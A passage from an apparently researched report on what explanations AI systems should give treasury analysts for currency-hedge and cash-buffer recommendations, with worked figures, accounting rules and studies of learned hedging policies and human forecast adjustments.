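The surplus $2m is therefore a bet that the dollar will fall, which the firm never meant to make. An explanation that lists "over-hedging cost: €0.18m" is misleading, because it presents one possible outcome of an open position as a fixed expense. It also exaggerates the typical loss. If the standard deviation of the rate over 90 days is 5 per cent, a move from $1.10 to $1.00 is about two standard deviations.

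A smaller hedge isn't automatically the cautious choice, since hedging too little also leaves an open position. If customers pay $12m, the firm has $3m unprotected. At $1.20 it receives €0.23m less for those dollars than it would have at $1.10, and at $1.00 it receives €0.27m more.

The forecast range implies a roughly one-in-three chance that receipts will fall short of $9m. That figure alone could alarm the analyst unnecessarily, because receipts of $8.9m would leave a surplus of only $0.1m, and the surplus loses money only if the euro falls. If the rate is independent of receipts and equally likely to end above or below $1.10, the chance of any loss from over-hedging is about one in six. The explanation should pair chances with amounts, such as a one-in-ten chance of a surplus of $2m or more.

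To decide on the $9m, the analyst needs to see:

- the forecast of dollar receipts, separate from any view on where the dollar is heading;
- the chance of over-hedging and by how much;
- the alternatives, with their costs;
- the policy limits, including hedges the firm already holds;
- the cost of unwinding the hedge if the receipts don't arrive.

### Keeping the exposure apart from the market view

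A system can recommend a larger hedge because it expects more dollars or because it expects each dollar to be worth less. Suppose it maximises the expected result minus a penalty of k times the variance, with all amounts in millions. Its recommendation is then:

h = h* + (F − E[X]) ÷ (2k × Var(X))

The first term covers the exposure. The second reflects a market view and is zero if the system expects the dollar to end at the forward price. With k at 1 and the same 5 per cent standard deviation, a system that expects the dollar to end 1 per cent below the forward price adds about $2.2m to the hedge.

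Two very different sets of forecasts can therefore lead to the same $9m hedge. One system might forecast receipts of $9.7m and a dollar that ends 0.3 per cent above the forward price, while another forecasts receipts of $6.8m and a dollar that ends 1 per cent below it. An analyst who approves the second system's hedge is approving a $2.2m currency bet, probably without the authority to do so. If the explanation lists the two terms separately, the analyst can see the bet and ask for the hedge with the second term set to zero.

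People also change the exposure forecast before it is used to set the hedge. At Agilent Technologies, a maker of laboratory instruments, local controllers manually refine the automated forecasts, according to EuroFinance's *Where AI meets human judgment in FX strategy*. Agilent's assistant treasurer, Nita Baindur, said that people use judgement in deciding how much to hedge and that the company deliberately keeps trade execution manual as a control. In a treasury like this, the explanation should list the model's original figure and every manual change, with the name of whoever made it. Otherwise, an analyst who finds a $10m forecast implausible won't know whether to check the model or ask a colleague.

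Mislabeled data can also distort the exposure. Garima Thakur, global treasurer at Creative Artists Agency, gave the example of someone tagging an acquisition payment as payroll, which leads the system to project a huge payroll every May. For the manufacturer, the equivalent error would be counting the one-off sale of an American warehouse as customer receipts. In EuroFinance's *AI handles the numbers but treasury handle the why* (2025), Thakur described AI forecasts as a useful second opinion and said that her team still runs Excel models in parallel. These are treasurers' descriptions of their own practice at industry events, so they show where errors might enter but not how well the manual checks catch them.

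### Smaller hedges, layers and options

The table compares several amounts the firm could sell forward. Currency risk here means the standard deviation of the difference between the euros the firm gets and what its receipts would be worth at $1.10. The figures are based on the assumptions that receipts and the exchange rate are independent and that the dollar's expected price equals the forward price.

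| Amount sold forward | Currency risk left | Chance of over-hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | €0.45m | None |
| $6m | €0.19m | About 4% |
| $8m | €0.12m | About 20% |
| $9m | €0.10m | About 33% |
| $9.7m | €0.09m | About 45% |

Selling $8m, which the analyst can do without asking anyone, achieves more than nine-tenths of the risk reduction that selling $9m would. The last $1m lowers the standard deviation by only about €23,000 and raises the chance of over-hedging by 13 percentage points.

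The firm could also hedge in layers, selling $6m now and up to $3m more in 30 days. Waiting helps if more customers will have confirmed their payments by then. But the euro value of the $3m could fall while the firm waits, and changes in that value over 30 days have a standard deviation of about €79,000. If the firm will know no more about its receipts after 30 days, it takes that risk for no benefit. An explanation for hedging in layers should therefore name the information the firm is waiting for.

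An option gives the firm the right, but not the obligation, to sell dollars at a set rate. The firm might sell $7m forward and buy an option to sell the other $2m at $1.10. A standard approximation puts the option's cost at about 2 per cent of the amount, or €36,000. If only $7m arrives and the euro is at $1.00, the firm lets the option lapse and loses €36,000, instead of the €180,000 it would have lost by selling the other $2m forward too. If $9m arrives and the euro is at $1.20, it uses the option and the full $9m is protected. But it pays the €36,000 in every case, even when a forward would have cost nothing. The analyst should see a bank's actual quote, since the approximation depends on the assumed 5 per cent.

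### Limits and the cost of getting out

Whether a hedge is within the limit depends on which hedges the limit covers. If the firm has already sold $1m of the same receipts forward, a further $9m brings the total to $10m, above the analyst's $8m limit. The explanation should list existing hedges next to the new one, so that the reviewer can check that the system hasn't overlooked them and recommended hedging the same dollars twice.

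Unwinding costs the bank's margin, which the bank can quote today, plus an amount that depends on the future exchange rate, which nobody knows in advance. Suppose an order worth $2m falls through on day 30, when the euro is at $1.05. The firm can buy $2m forward for the original date at about €1.90m, while its first contract pays €1.82m. It fixes a loss of about €0.09m, plus the margin, and no longer has an open position. For a surplus of $2m, each cent the euro falls below $1.10 costs about €17,000. This figure is more useful to the analyst than a single estimate of the loss, because they can apply it to any rate they think plausible.

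If a customer pays late, the firm can move the hedge to the new payment date by buying the dollars it needs now and selling the same amount forward again. It still settles the gain or loss on the first contract in cash, but the late dollars offset it when they arrive, which doesn't happen if the customer never pays. A forecast of "$7m by day 90" doesn't separate late payments from those that will never arrive, so the explanation should include how much of the shortfall the system expects to arrive later.

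### What hedge accounting asks of the forecast

Firms normally record a forward's market value in their accounts at each reporting date and count the change as profit or loss. The sale that the forward protects may not be recorded until later, so a sensible hedge can make profits look erratic. Hedge accounting aligns the timing of the two. In a cash flow hedge, the firm keeps the effective part of the forward's gain or loss in a reserve within equity and moves it to profit or loss when the sale affects profit.

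Hedge accounting is optional and has conditions. Under AASB's *Chapter 6 Hedge accounting*, the Australian Accounting Standards Board's text of the international standard IFRS 9, a forecast transaction must be "highly probable" before a firm can designate it as the hedged item. According to IFRS Foundation's *IFRS 9 Financial Instruments*, firms may instead keep the hedge accounting rules of an older standard, IAS 39. Those rules also require forecast transactions to be highly probable. US GAAP, the American standards, requires the transaction to be "probable", which means likely to occur and requires more than a chance just above 50%. The two tests are therefore closer than their wording suggests.

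The condition applies only to forecast transactions. Invoices the firm has already sent are assets on its balance sheet, and signed orders may be firm commitments, so neither has to meet it. The explanation should therefore divide the expected dollars into amounts the firm has invoiced, amounts customers have ordered and amounts the model predicts.

If all the receipts came from sales the firm had not yet made, the forecast range would be directly relevant to the test. There is a 90 per cent chance of at least $7m, about an 80 per cent chance of at least $8m, and about a two-in-three chance of at least $9m. The IFRS 9 chapter sets no percentage, but the case for calling $7m highly probable is clearly much stronger than for $9m. The firm could still sell $9m forward, because AASB's text allows it to designate a proportion of a contract. It could designate seven-ninths and let the rest affect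 profit as the rate moves.

The firm must also document the hedging relationship at the start. The documents must identify the forward, the receipts it hedges and the risk, and state the firm's objective and strategy. They must also explain how the firm will judge the hedge's effectiveness, what might make it ineffective, and how the firm set the ratio of hedge to exposure. A good explanation of the recommendation already contains most of this. If the system produces only "$9m, based on strong receipts", someone has to reconstruct the reasons on the day of the trade, because documents written a month later don't meet the requirement.

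The description of the receipts must be specific. Guidance from the accounting firm PwC quotes an American rule under which a firm can hedge the first 15,000 units it sells in a period but not the last 15,000, because nobody can identify the last ones until the period is over. By the same reasoning, the manufacturer could designate the first $7m of dollar sales in the quarter but not the last $2m. PwC notes that American rules also require the firm to show that the transaction remains probable throughout the hedge. The treasury therefore needs updated forecasts after it trades.

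The table sets out what happens if the forecast weakens.

| State of the forecast | IFRS 9 | US GAAP |
|---|---|---|
| Still meets the test | Hedge accounting continues | Hedge accounting continues |
| No longer meets the test, but the sale may well happen | The firm stops hedge accounting; past gains and losses stay in equity while it still expects the sale | The firm stops; past gains and losses stay in equity until the sale affects earnings |
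| The firm has given up on the sale | It moves past gains and losses to profit or loss at once | It does the same once it is probable that the sale will not occur |

The thresholds in the last row differ. IFRS 9 requires only that the firm no longer expects the sale, while US GAAP requires that the sale probably won't occur. A firm could therefore reasonably treat the same order differently under the two sets of rules if the order had a 40 per cent chance of surviving. US GAAP also allows for delay, which is another reason to separate late sales from lost ones. According to Deloitte's *FASB Issues Staff Q&A on the Effects of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, the immediate transfer generally applies only if the transaction probably won't occur by the end of the original period or within the following two months.

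Suppose the euro is at $1.05 at the reporting date and the forward on $9m has lost about €0.39m, all of it in the reserve. If the firm no longer expects $2m of the sales, about €0.09m of that loss moves into the quarter's profit or loss. The total loss is the same, but the firm's managers have to report part of it sooner. An analyst should know whether a system recommends a smaller hedge to reduce currency risk or to avoid this kind of surprise in the accounts, because the second reason can leave the firm's cash less protected.

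### Policies that learn to hedge

Hedging with one forward a quarter hardly requires machine learning, but banks that sell options have a harder problem. The amount they will owe depends on the future share price, so they buy and sell the share repeatedly to offset the risk. Textbook formulas such as the Black-Scholes model give the number of shares to hold, assuming that trading is free and continuous.

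Buehler, Gonon and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Hedging*, trained neural networks to choose the holdings directly. Their software simulates many possible price paths. On each trading date, a network takes in the market data and the current holding and returns a new holding. At the end of each path, the software calculates the result:

result = −Z + p + Σ δₖ(Sₖ₊₁ − Sₖ) − C

Z is the payment due on the option, p is the price the seller charged, δₖ is the holding on date k, Sₖ is the share price on that date, and C is the total cost of trading. The software then adjusts the networks to improve a chosen measure of risk across all the paths, and repeats the process.

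In the main test, the networks hedged an option over 30 days with daily trades, in a simulated market where volatility changed at random. When they were trained to improve the average of the worst half of outcomes, with no trading costs, they performed almost exactly like the textbook hedge. When Buehler and colleagues targeted the worst 1 per cent instead, extreme losses shrank but the average hedging error grew. The amount the seller would have to charge rose from 1.94 to 3.49, for an option with a standard price of 1.69. The simulated market was the same in both cases, so the explanation of a learned hedge has to state the objective. Someone looking only at the holdings couldn't tell whether the networks had learned badly or had learned to avoid rare disasters.

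*X Hedging* (Aaslund, Berge and colleagues, 2026) replaces the neural networks with decision trees to make such a system easier to explain. It uses LightGBM, which builds trees one after another, each improving on those before it, and adds up their outputs. Each trading date has its own set of trees. Trees can't be trained the way neural networks are, so the software fits one date's set at a time while holding the others fixed, first from the last date to the first and then in random order.

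The trees performed well in the comparison, which used only simulated prices, with 200,000 paths for training and 100,000 for testing. For one option with trading costs of 0.1 per cent and a starting share price of 1, the standard deviation of the final result was 0.00585 with trees and 0.00589 with neural networks. The trees took about 30 per cent less computing time on average. With a tenth of the training data, they stayed close to the textbook hedge, while the neural networks often strayed from it. In a separate test with sudden price jumps, the average loss in the worst 0.5 per cent of cases was 18.2 per cent of the starting share price with trees and 20.8 per cent with a standard formula.

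The evidence on explanation is much weaker. Aaslund and colleagues did not test any users. Their claim about explanation rests on the type of model and on a study by Herm and colleagues, which they cite as finding that people understand groups of trees almost as well as single trees. They accept that such groups are not fully explainable in the strictest sense. Their illustration follows a share price of 1.03 through one tree to an output of 0.06, but the actual hedge is a weighted sum of the outputs of many trees. The settings allow up to 85 new trees in the last round of training for a single date. A reviewer could trace them all and still not know why the thresholds were set where they are.

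The test was also unlikely to show an advantage for trees. The only input on each date was the share price, so a reader can see the whole policy by plotting the holding against the price. Aaslund and colleagues publish such plots, and the neural network's curve is as easy to read as the trees' curve. They also smoothed the trees' curves for display, so the plots look tidier than the policy used for trading. Trees could still be useful to reviewers because each end point shows how many training cases reached it, from 21 to 1,952 in one example. A small number means that the system has seen few similar situations.

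Another approach is to describe what a learned policy does with a short formula. Zernikov (2026), in *What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?*, did this using real prices of options on the S&P 500 index. He trained a neural network to hedge options over 21 trading days, penalising it for daily losses but not for gains, and tested it on each year from 2015 to 2023 after training it only on earlier data. The network usually held a smaller hedge than the Black-Scholes formula gives. A fall in the index often raises expected volatility, which makes options more valuable and offsets part of the loss, so a full hedge can be too large.

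Zernikov then used software to search for formulas that imitated the network. The formula for 2017 adds m − 1.045 to the Black-Scholes hedge, where m is the index's forward price divided by the price at which the option holder can buy. When the two prices are equal, m is 1 and the hedge falls by 0.045, for example from 0.530 to 0.485, which anyone can check in seconds. The formulas differed from the network by 0.021 on average in the test years, so they explain it only approximately. A firm can avoid this problem by trading the formula itself instead of the network.

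The readable formula failed in the same periods as the network. In 2022, when the index fell 19.9 per cent and volatility did little to offset the fall, both did significantly worse than Black-Scholes on the measure used in training. The formula did even worse than the network, although it was much easier to read. On days when the index and the option both fell, the network's hedge recovered about 92 per cent of the average option loss, against 101 per cent for Black-Scholes. In 2023 both had a more variable final result than Black-Scholes, partly because variance also counts unusually good outcomes as risk. These tests ignored trading costs and concerned index options, so they don't show how a learned policy would handle uncertain dollar receipts. An analyst reviewing such a policy should still ask for the periods in which it did worst, as well as its formula.

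## What must the explanation of a liquidity recommendation show, and how does it differ?

A firm can keep its currency risk close to the minimum by selling its expected dollar receipts forward, but it will run short of cash about half the time if it holds only its expected cash need. The explanation for raising the cash buffer from €4m to €6m therefore has to deal mainly with months when the firm needs more cash than expected.

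### The largest shortfall within the month

A buffer has to cover the day in the period when the cash balance is lowest. Suppose the firm must pay €5m in wages and supplier bills on day 10, and a customer who owes it €5m is equally likely to pay on day 5 or day 15. The month's net cash flow is zero either way, but the firm needs no buffer if the customer pays on day 5 and needs €5m for five days if the customer pays on day 15. The average forecast shows half the money arriving on each date, so its lowest point is €2.5m below the starting balance. A €2.5m buffer looks sufficient on that forecast but would be too small half the time.

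The amount the buffer has to cover is the largest cumulative shortfall:

N = the largest value, over all days t, of (payments up to day t − receipts up to day t)

N is zero if receipts always stay ahead of payments. The system has to find the lowest cash balance in each possible version of the month before comparing how those low points vary. The analyst should see the date of the low point and the payments that cause it. A customer who pays ten days late barely affects the hedge, because the firm can move the forward to the new date, but the same delay can increase the buffer the firm needs by the full payment.

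### What a larger buffer implies about the cost of running short

Let b be the buffer, c_u the cost of each euro the firm is short, and c_o the cost of each euro it holds and doesn't need. One more euro in the buffer saves c_u if the need turns out larger than b, and costs c_o if it doesn't. The firm should keep adding euros until the two balance:

c_u × P(N > b) = c_o × P(N ≤ b)

Rearranging gives the share of months that the buffer should cover:

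P(N ≤ b) = c_u ÷ (c_u + c_o)

Inventory researchers call this the newsvendor rule, after a seller who has to buy newspapers before knowing how many people will want one. A treasury can also use it to work backwards from a buffer to the shortfall cost it implies. Suppose the system forecasts a 30-day need of €4m at the 90th percentile and €6m at the 99th, and idle cash costs 0.2 per cent over the 30 days.

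| Buffer | Months covered | Implied cost of a shortfall | Cost of being €1m short |
|---|---|---|---|
| €4m | 90% | 0.2% × 0.90 ÷ 0.10 = 1.8% | €18,000 |
| €6m | 99% | 0.2% × 0.99 ÷ 0.01 = 19.8% | €198,000 |

Few analysts could say whether 99 per cent is the right level of safety, but many would know roughly what a €1m shortfall would cost. If it led only to a ten-day overdraft at 12 per cent a year, the cost would be about 0.33 per cent of the shortfall, and the rule would set the buffer at the 62nd percentile, well below €4m. If it meant missing the payroll or breaching a condition of the firm's main loan, a cost of 19.8 per cent might be too low.

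The 19.8 per cent applies to the last euro of the €6m, so it overstates how costly the analyst must believe a shortfall to be to prefer €6m to €4m. A bell curve fitted to the two percentiles has an average need of about €1.5m. On that curve, the extra €2m costs €4,000 to hold and reduces the expected shortfall by about €84,000, so €6m is better than €4m if a shortfall costs more than about 5 per cent of the missing amount. At that cost, the best buffer would be about €4.9m, which the explanation should mention if the system can recommend any amount.

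A constant cost per euro is also a simplification, because a firm €10,000 short on payday may suffer almost as much as one €1m short. If every shortfall costs the same fixed sum, the same bell curve implies a sum of about €22,000 for the €4m buffer and €144,000 for the €6m one. An explanation could give both versions, since a treasurer may find the cost of one missed payment easier to judge than a percentage.

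### Why did the buffer change?

The system could recommend €6m because of a new forecast, a new assumption about costs or a different risk tolerance. The analyst has different things to check in each case, even though the figure is the same.

| What changed | Example | What the analyst should check |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast | The 90th percentile of the need rises from €4m to €6m because a large customer has begun paying late | The payment records behind the change |
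| The assumed cost of a shortfall | It rises from 1.8% to 19.8% because a new loan requires a minimum cash balance | The loan agreement, and who entered the figure |
| The risk tolerance | The firm moves its target from the 90th to the 99th percentile | Whether someone with the authority to change the target did so |

Cost and risk tolerance are easy to confuse. The newsvendor rule minimises average cost, so it treats one loss of €200,000 as no worse than ten losses of €20,000. A firm that could survive the ten small losses but not the large one may reasonably choose a higher percentile than the rule gives.

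The system can separate the causes by running the new forecast with the old target and the old forecast with the new target. If the first run still gives €4m, the increase does not come from the firm's customers or bills. An adequate explanation might read: "The forecast has not changed. The buffer rises because the target moved from the 90th to the 99th percentile on 1 June." The analyst can act on a changed forecast after checking it, but a changed target is a policy matter that the analyst should escalate if nobody has approved it.

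An analyst should seldom delay a recommendation to hold more cash. Holding the extra €2m costs €4,000 a month, less than the €5,000 check that was worth making on the hedge. If the firm has the money and the analyst has the authority, the analyst can raise the buffer first and ask questions afterwards. If the recommendation is to cut the buffer, the questions should come first.

### Checking a forecast of rare months

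The obvious way to check a forecast is to count the months in which the actual need exceeded it. Over 60 months, a sound forecast of the 90th percentile should fail this way about six times, give or take two. A sound forecast of the 99th percentile should fail 0.6 times on average, and has a 55 per cent chance of never failing. Even a 99th-percentile forecast that fails three times as often as it should has about a one in six chance of never failing in that period. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a forecast covers at least 99 per cent of months, a firm would need 299 months without a failure, or nearly 25 years.

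Some treasuries get more data by starting a new 30-day window every day. This produces hundreds of windows a year, but one bad week falls into about 30 of them, so the count looks much more informative than it is.

Counting failures also ignores their size, and a forecast can pass by being uselessly high. Quantile loss, also called pinball loss, penalises forecasts that are too high as well as those that are too low. For a forecast q of percentile τ (written as a fraction) and an actual need y, it is:

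- τ × (y − q) if the need exceeds the forecast;
- (1 − τ) × (q − y) if it doesn't.

If the system forecasts €6m at the 99th percentile and the need in a quiet month is €3m, the loss is 0.01 × €3m, or €30,000. If the need in a bad month is €7m, the loss is 0.99 × €1m, or €990,000. Multiplying each loss by 20 per cent, the sum of c_u and c_o for the €6m buffer, gives the cost in the newsvendor rule, which is €6,000 for the quiet month and €198,000 for the bad one. Quantile loss is therefore proportional to the treasury's cost, and the forecast with the lower average loss would have given the cheaper buffers. But the one bad month counts as much as 33 quiet ones, so a comparison of two forecasts can depend on a single late payment in 2023.

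Conformal prediction corrects a forecast using its past errors, without assuming that those errors follow a bell curve or any other shape. For the buffer, the treasury would subtract each past forecast from the actual need, rank the differences from smallest to largest, and add one from near the top of the ranking to the new forecast. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) adds an infinite error to the list before ranking, to allow for a month worse than any on record. With n past months, a 99 per cent bound uses the error at position 0.99 × (n + 1), rounded up. With 60 months, that is the 61st of 61 errors, which is the infinite one, so the method can't give a usable buffer. It needs at least 99 months, and with exactly 99 the correction is the largest error so far. A 90 per cent bound needs only nine months.

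The guarantee also requires exchangeability, which means that the past months and the next one could have come in any order without changing the probabilities. Noorani and colleagues call this assumption fragile in practice. In a treasury, it fails whenever the firm grows, a big customer changes its terms, or analysts start working differently because of the system. The 99 per cent is also an average over all months, so the record could be much worse every December.

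Noorani and colleagues use the method to combine a person's judgement with a model's. The person proposes a range, and the AI removes values that look unlikely and adds values the person may have missed. One limit caps how often the AI discards a right answer the person had included, and a second sets how often it must recover a right answer the person had left out. In tests on images, medical cases and numerical predictions, suitably tuned combinations covered more outcomes than the person or the AI alone, gave smaller ranges, or did both. Setting the second limit requires past cases in which the person's range missed the right answer. A treasury that wants the AI to recover 90 per cent of an analyst's misses needs nine past misses. If the analyst's range misses the actual need one month in ten, collecting them takes about 90 months.

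The online version of the method does not assume that the data are exchangeable, and it adjusts the range after every result. With a 99 per cent target, each miss widens the range 99 times as much as each success narrows it. This suits a shop that forecasts thousands of sales a week, but a treasury would get the correction only after running out of cash.

A reviewer can test the 90th percentile of a monthly cash need against the record, but statistical checks reveal little about the 99th. For that, the reviewer can ask how the system got from the 90th percentile to the 99th. The most useful evidence is a list of what goes wrong in the simulated months in which the need reaches about €6m. If the two largest customers both pay a month late in most of those months, the analyst can ask the sales department whether those customers share an owner or a market. If instead 40 small customers pay late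 on the same day for no common reason, the forecast probably has a fault.

### Money that may not be there on the day

The buffer can also fail when the forecast of the need is right, because some of the money in it isn't available. The simplest case is timing within the day. A balance can be positive at the end of the day but €3m short at noon, when payroll has gone out and customers' payments haven't arrived. Banks manage this problem constantly. *AI agents for cash management in payment systems* (Aldasoro and Desai, 2025), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, describes how banks may hold back outgoing payments until incoming ones can fund them. If enough banks do this at once, the delays spread and can cause gridlock.

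AI systems could make such delays more common. According to an International Monetary Fund (IMF) paper reported by Payment Expert (2026), agents that rely on similar models and signals could act in unison and create stress. If many firms' systems respond to the same bad news by paying a few days later, each firm's receipts will fall behind forecast just when its system has recommended more caution. The IMF describes the use of such agents as still experimental, so this is a possible future risk.

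Trapped cash is money that the group owns but can't move in time. A subsidiary might hold €2.5m in a country where transfers abroad need official approval, or it might need the money to meet a legal minimum. A group with €6m in total would then have only €3.5m to meet a bill at head office tomorrow. The explanation should list the buffer by the date each part becomes usable, because a single total can lead reviewers to count trapped cash as available.

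Credit lines need more thought, because a bank is more likely to refuse credit when the firm is in trouble. Suppose the firm covers its €6m with €4m of cash and a €2m line, and the line is unavailable 5 per cent of the time. The need exceeds €4m in 10 per cent of months and €6m in 1 per cent, so the firm depends on the line in the 9 per cent between. If the line fails independently of the need, the chance of running short is:

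1% + 9% × 5% = 1.45%

Now suppose the line fails in 30 per cent of the months in which the firm needs more than €4m, and rarely otherwise, so that it is still unavailable about 5 per cent of the time overall. The chance becomes:

1% + 9% × 30% = 3.7%

The credit line looks equally reliable on average in both cases, so the explanation should show the analyst whether the bank has committed to lend, which conditions the firm must meet for that commitment to hold, and whether a bad month would breach them. It should also give the buffer without the line, here €4m, to show how much difference the line makes.

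### Testing a language model as a cash manager

Aldasoro and Desai asked whether a general-purpose language model with no special training in payments could manage a bank's cash during the day. They gave ChatGPT's o3 model short descriptions of invented situations and asked what it would do, repeating each of the three main prompts ten times. Its answers were mostly sensible, but the reasons it gave need closer examination.

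In the first situation, the bank has $10 and two payments of $1 waiting, and an urgent payment of $10 may arrive next. The model delayed both small payments all ten times. It also did so every time when Aldasoro and Desai set the chance of the urgent payment at six values from 50 per cent down to 0.5 per cent. At 0.1 per cent, it delayed both payments seven times out of ten. They take this as evidence of a clear precautionary motive.

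The implied costs suggest a less flattering reading. Delaying $2 for certain to avoid a possible delay of $10 makes sense only if:

chance of the urgent payment × 10 × cost of delaying an urgent dollar > 2 × cost of delaying an ordinary dollar

At a 50 per cent chance, delaying an urgent dollar needs to cost only 0.4 times as much as delaying an ordinary one. At 0.5 per cent it must cost 40 times as much, and at 0.1 per cent 200 times. The prompt gave no costs. The model may have assumed that urgent payments are extremely important, but it may equally have followed a rule that ignores the probability, such as "always protect the urgent payment". The consistency of its answers isn't enough to tell which it did.

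In the second situation, payments of $1 and $2 are waiting, the bank has a 90 per cent chance of receiving $2, and there is a 50 per cent chance that it will have to make an urgent $10 payment in the next period. In nine runs out of ten, the model sent the $1 and held the $2 back to preserve cash. Aldasoro and Desai accept that this wasn't fully optimal. If the incoming $2 arrives, the bank can send its own $2 payment and still have exactly $10. If it doesn't arrive, sending even $1 leaves too little for the urgent payment. So unless the bank can borrow the shortfall, sending the $1 instead of the $2 gives the urgent payment no extra protection.

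The third situation is closest to setting a buffer. The bank can reserve cash at a cost of 1.5 per cent. It must pay $5 in the first period and has a 90 per cent chance of owing an urgent $10 payment in the second. It also has a 99 per cent chance of receiving $5 in each period. Delays cost 1 per cent for the first payment and 1.5 per cent for the urgent one, and the bank must borrow at a higher rate to cover any gap left at the end. The model reserved $5 in eight runs out of ten. Reserving $5 is the right answer if incoming money can fund payments in the same period. With borrowing at 2 per cent, for example, its expected cost is about 8 cents, against 15 cents for reserving $10 and 23 cents for reserving nothing.

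But the summary of the model's reasoning gives the chance of having to borrow as 0.00045, on the mistaken basis that both receipts would have to fail. One failure is enough to leave the bank short of the urgent $10, so the chance is 0.9 × (1 − 0.99²), or about 0.018, which is 40 times higher. A reviewer who checked only the $5 would have approved a good decision along with a badly wrong estimate of its risk, and might have relied on that estimate the next time.

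Aldasoro and Desai also had ChatGPT's agent mode fill in an online questionnaire on its own. The agent tended to ask for human help when a question described suspicious instructions, such as several $50m transfers from a client who normally sends between $1m and $5m. The paper doesn't compare the model's answers with those of human cash managers, and none of the tests used live data, so the paper can't show whether a treasury would do better or worse with the model. Aldasoro and Desai recommend keeping a person involved in high-stakes decisions.

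### When do people improve the forecast?

An analyst who disagrees with the €6m will often want to change the forecast it is based on. Blanc and Setzer (2015), in *Improving Forecast Accuracy by Guided Manual Overwrite in Forecast Debiasing*, provide the evidence from the setting most like a treasury. They studied cash-flow forecasts that local staff prepared at the 34 largest subsidiaries of a multinational, in 25 currencies, along with actual results from 2008 to 2013. The head office used the forecasts to manage liquidity and currency risk.

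They corrected each forecast for its author's usual errors with a simple formula:

corrected forecast = a + b × original forecast

Software estimated a and b from past forecasts and results. When it gave recent months more weight, the correction reduced the percentage error by a median of 8.0 per cent. When it weighted all months equally, the correction brought no overall improvement, presumably because people's biases change.

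The correction also spoiled some good forecasts. More than a quarter of the forecasts it changed most had very small errors to begin with, below the typical error of the best group. The staff may have known about a one-off payment that past data could not reveal. Blanc and Setzer therefore propose that software should prompt forecasters to justify or revise a figure only when it falls outside the expected range and the amount is large. They had not yet tested this procedure, but a treasury could apply it in reverse and ask analysts for a reason whenever they change the system's forecast by more than a set amount.

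Research on product demand shows which adjustments to forecasts tend to help. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies. At three of the companies, people's adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, which suggests optimism.

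A later analysis, *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025), was less encouraging about people's adjustments in general. It combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved forecasts for only just over half of the products. It found little sign that people were using relevant information the software lacked. Upward adjustments were again more likely than downward ones to make forecasts worse.

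For cash, optimism about receipts is more dangerous than pessimism because it makes the buffer smaller. If what applies to demand planners also applies here, an analyst should need stronger evidence to raise expected receipts than to lower them. A small change made because the figure "feels high" is probably best left out.

The time horizon also matters. Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023), in *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, randomly assigned 1,888 products sold through a Chinese online retailer to three forecasting processes. In one, software worked alone. In the others, experienced forecasters could step in at two of the six steps, or at all six. The table shows the average forecast error, as the study measured it, for the two cases that differ most.

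| | Software alone | People at two steps | People at all six steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established products, 13 weeks ahead | 1.59 | 1.35 | 0.78 |
| New products, 2 weeks ahead | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.99 |

Thirteen weeks is almost exactly the 90-day hedge's horizon, and two weeks is closer to the buffer's. But the value of human adjustment seems to depend on the product's novelty as well as the horizon, since limited human involvement gave the best results for established products two weeks ahead. The horizon alone is therefore not enough reason for analysts to adjust the hedge forecast and leave the buffer forecast alone. Revilla and colleagues also based their results on the last week of a 50-week trial that ended in April 2020, early in the pandemic, when any forecasting process might have performed unusually.

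Other research suggests the opposite about uncertainty. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of a study at a large retailer, reports that managers improved forecasts by overriding the model when past data were limited or uncertainty was high. Those managers chose when to step in, whereas Revilla and colleagues assigned people to products, which may explain part of the difference. The summary also warns that pressure from others and badly designed incentives can make overrides harmful. An analyst whose manager wants to free up cash before the end of the quarter faces this kind of pressure.

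A more accurate forecast doesn't always lead to a better decision. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports a field experiment at a chain of spare-parts shops, where letting merchants override the forecasts behind an inventory system raised profits by 4.92 per cent on average. It also found that accuracy and profit need not rise together. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) summarises a bakery study in which AI support made sales forecasts more accurate and reduced waste, but the bakery sold less. Similarly, a forecast can get closer to the average cash need while leaving the firm more exposed to a bad month. These studies all concern expected demand or cash flow, so none shows whether people can improve an estimate of a 99th percentile.

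### The hedge and the buffer compared

Suppose the forecasts of dollar receipts and of the 30-day cash need both become 50 per cent more uncertain, with their averages unchanged. If receipts and the exchange rate are independent, the hedge that minimises variance stays the same. On the bell curve used above, the 99 per cent buffer rises from €6m to about €8.2m. An explanation that reports only the average forecasts would omit the entire reason for the larger buffer.

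Most of the differences in the table follow from the formulas or from how the transactions work. Only the last row is based on an experiment, which concerned retail products.

| | Hedge | Cash buffer | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant part of the distribution | The mean of the receipts, adjusted for any link with the exchange rate | The upper tail of the largest cumulative shortfall | Derived from the variance formula and the newsvendor rule |
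| Asymmetry of loss | Slight: hedging too much or too little leaves an open position | Strong: a missing euro costs 9 times as much as an idle one at €4m, and 99 times at €6m | Derived, using the example's costs |
| Time to decide | Until the bank's cut-off; the rate can move while the analyst waits | Until the money can no longer arrive before the low point | Derived from how the transactions work |
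| Reversibility | The firm can unwind it, at that day's rate | The firm can usually release spare cash, but can't undo a missed payment | Derived from how the transactions work |
| Evidence to show | Expected receipts, any market view, the chance and size of over-hedging, existing hedges | The date and causes of the low point, the implied shortfall cost, the usable cash, the terms of credit lines | Derived from the rows above |
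| Usual trigger for escalation | An amount over the limit, or a currency bet | A new shortfall cost or risk target, or reliance on doubtful credit | Derived from who has authority; untested |
| Value of human changes to the forecast | Greater at 13 weeks, for established products | Mixed at 2 weeks; harmful for new products | Tested on retail demand, not in a treasury |

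## What do financial rules ask of the explanation and the reviewer?

The main financial rules on AI don't require the manufacturer to explain the $9m hedge to its analyst, or to show that the analyst checked it. These rules either cover banks, insurers and investment firms or protect individuals. If the analyst worked in a bank's treasury, much more guidance would apply, though little of it would be law.

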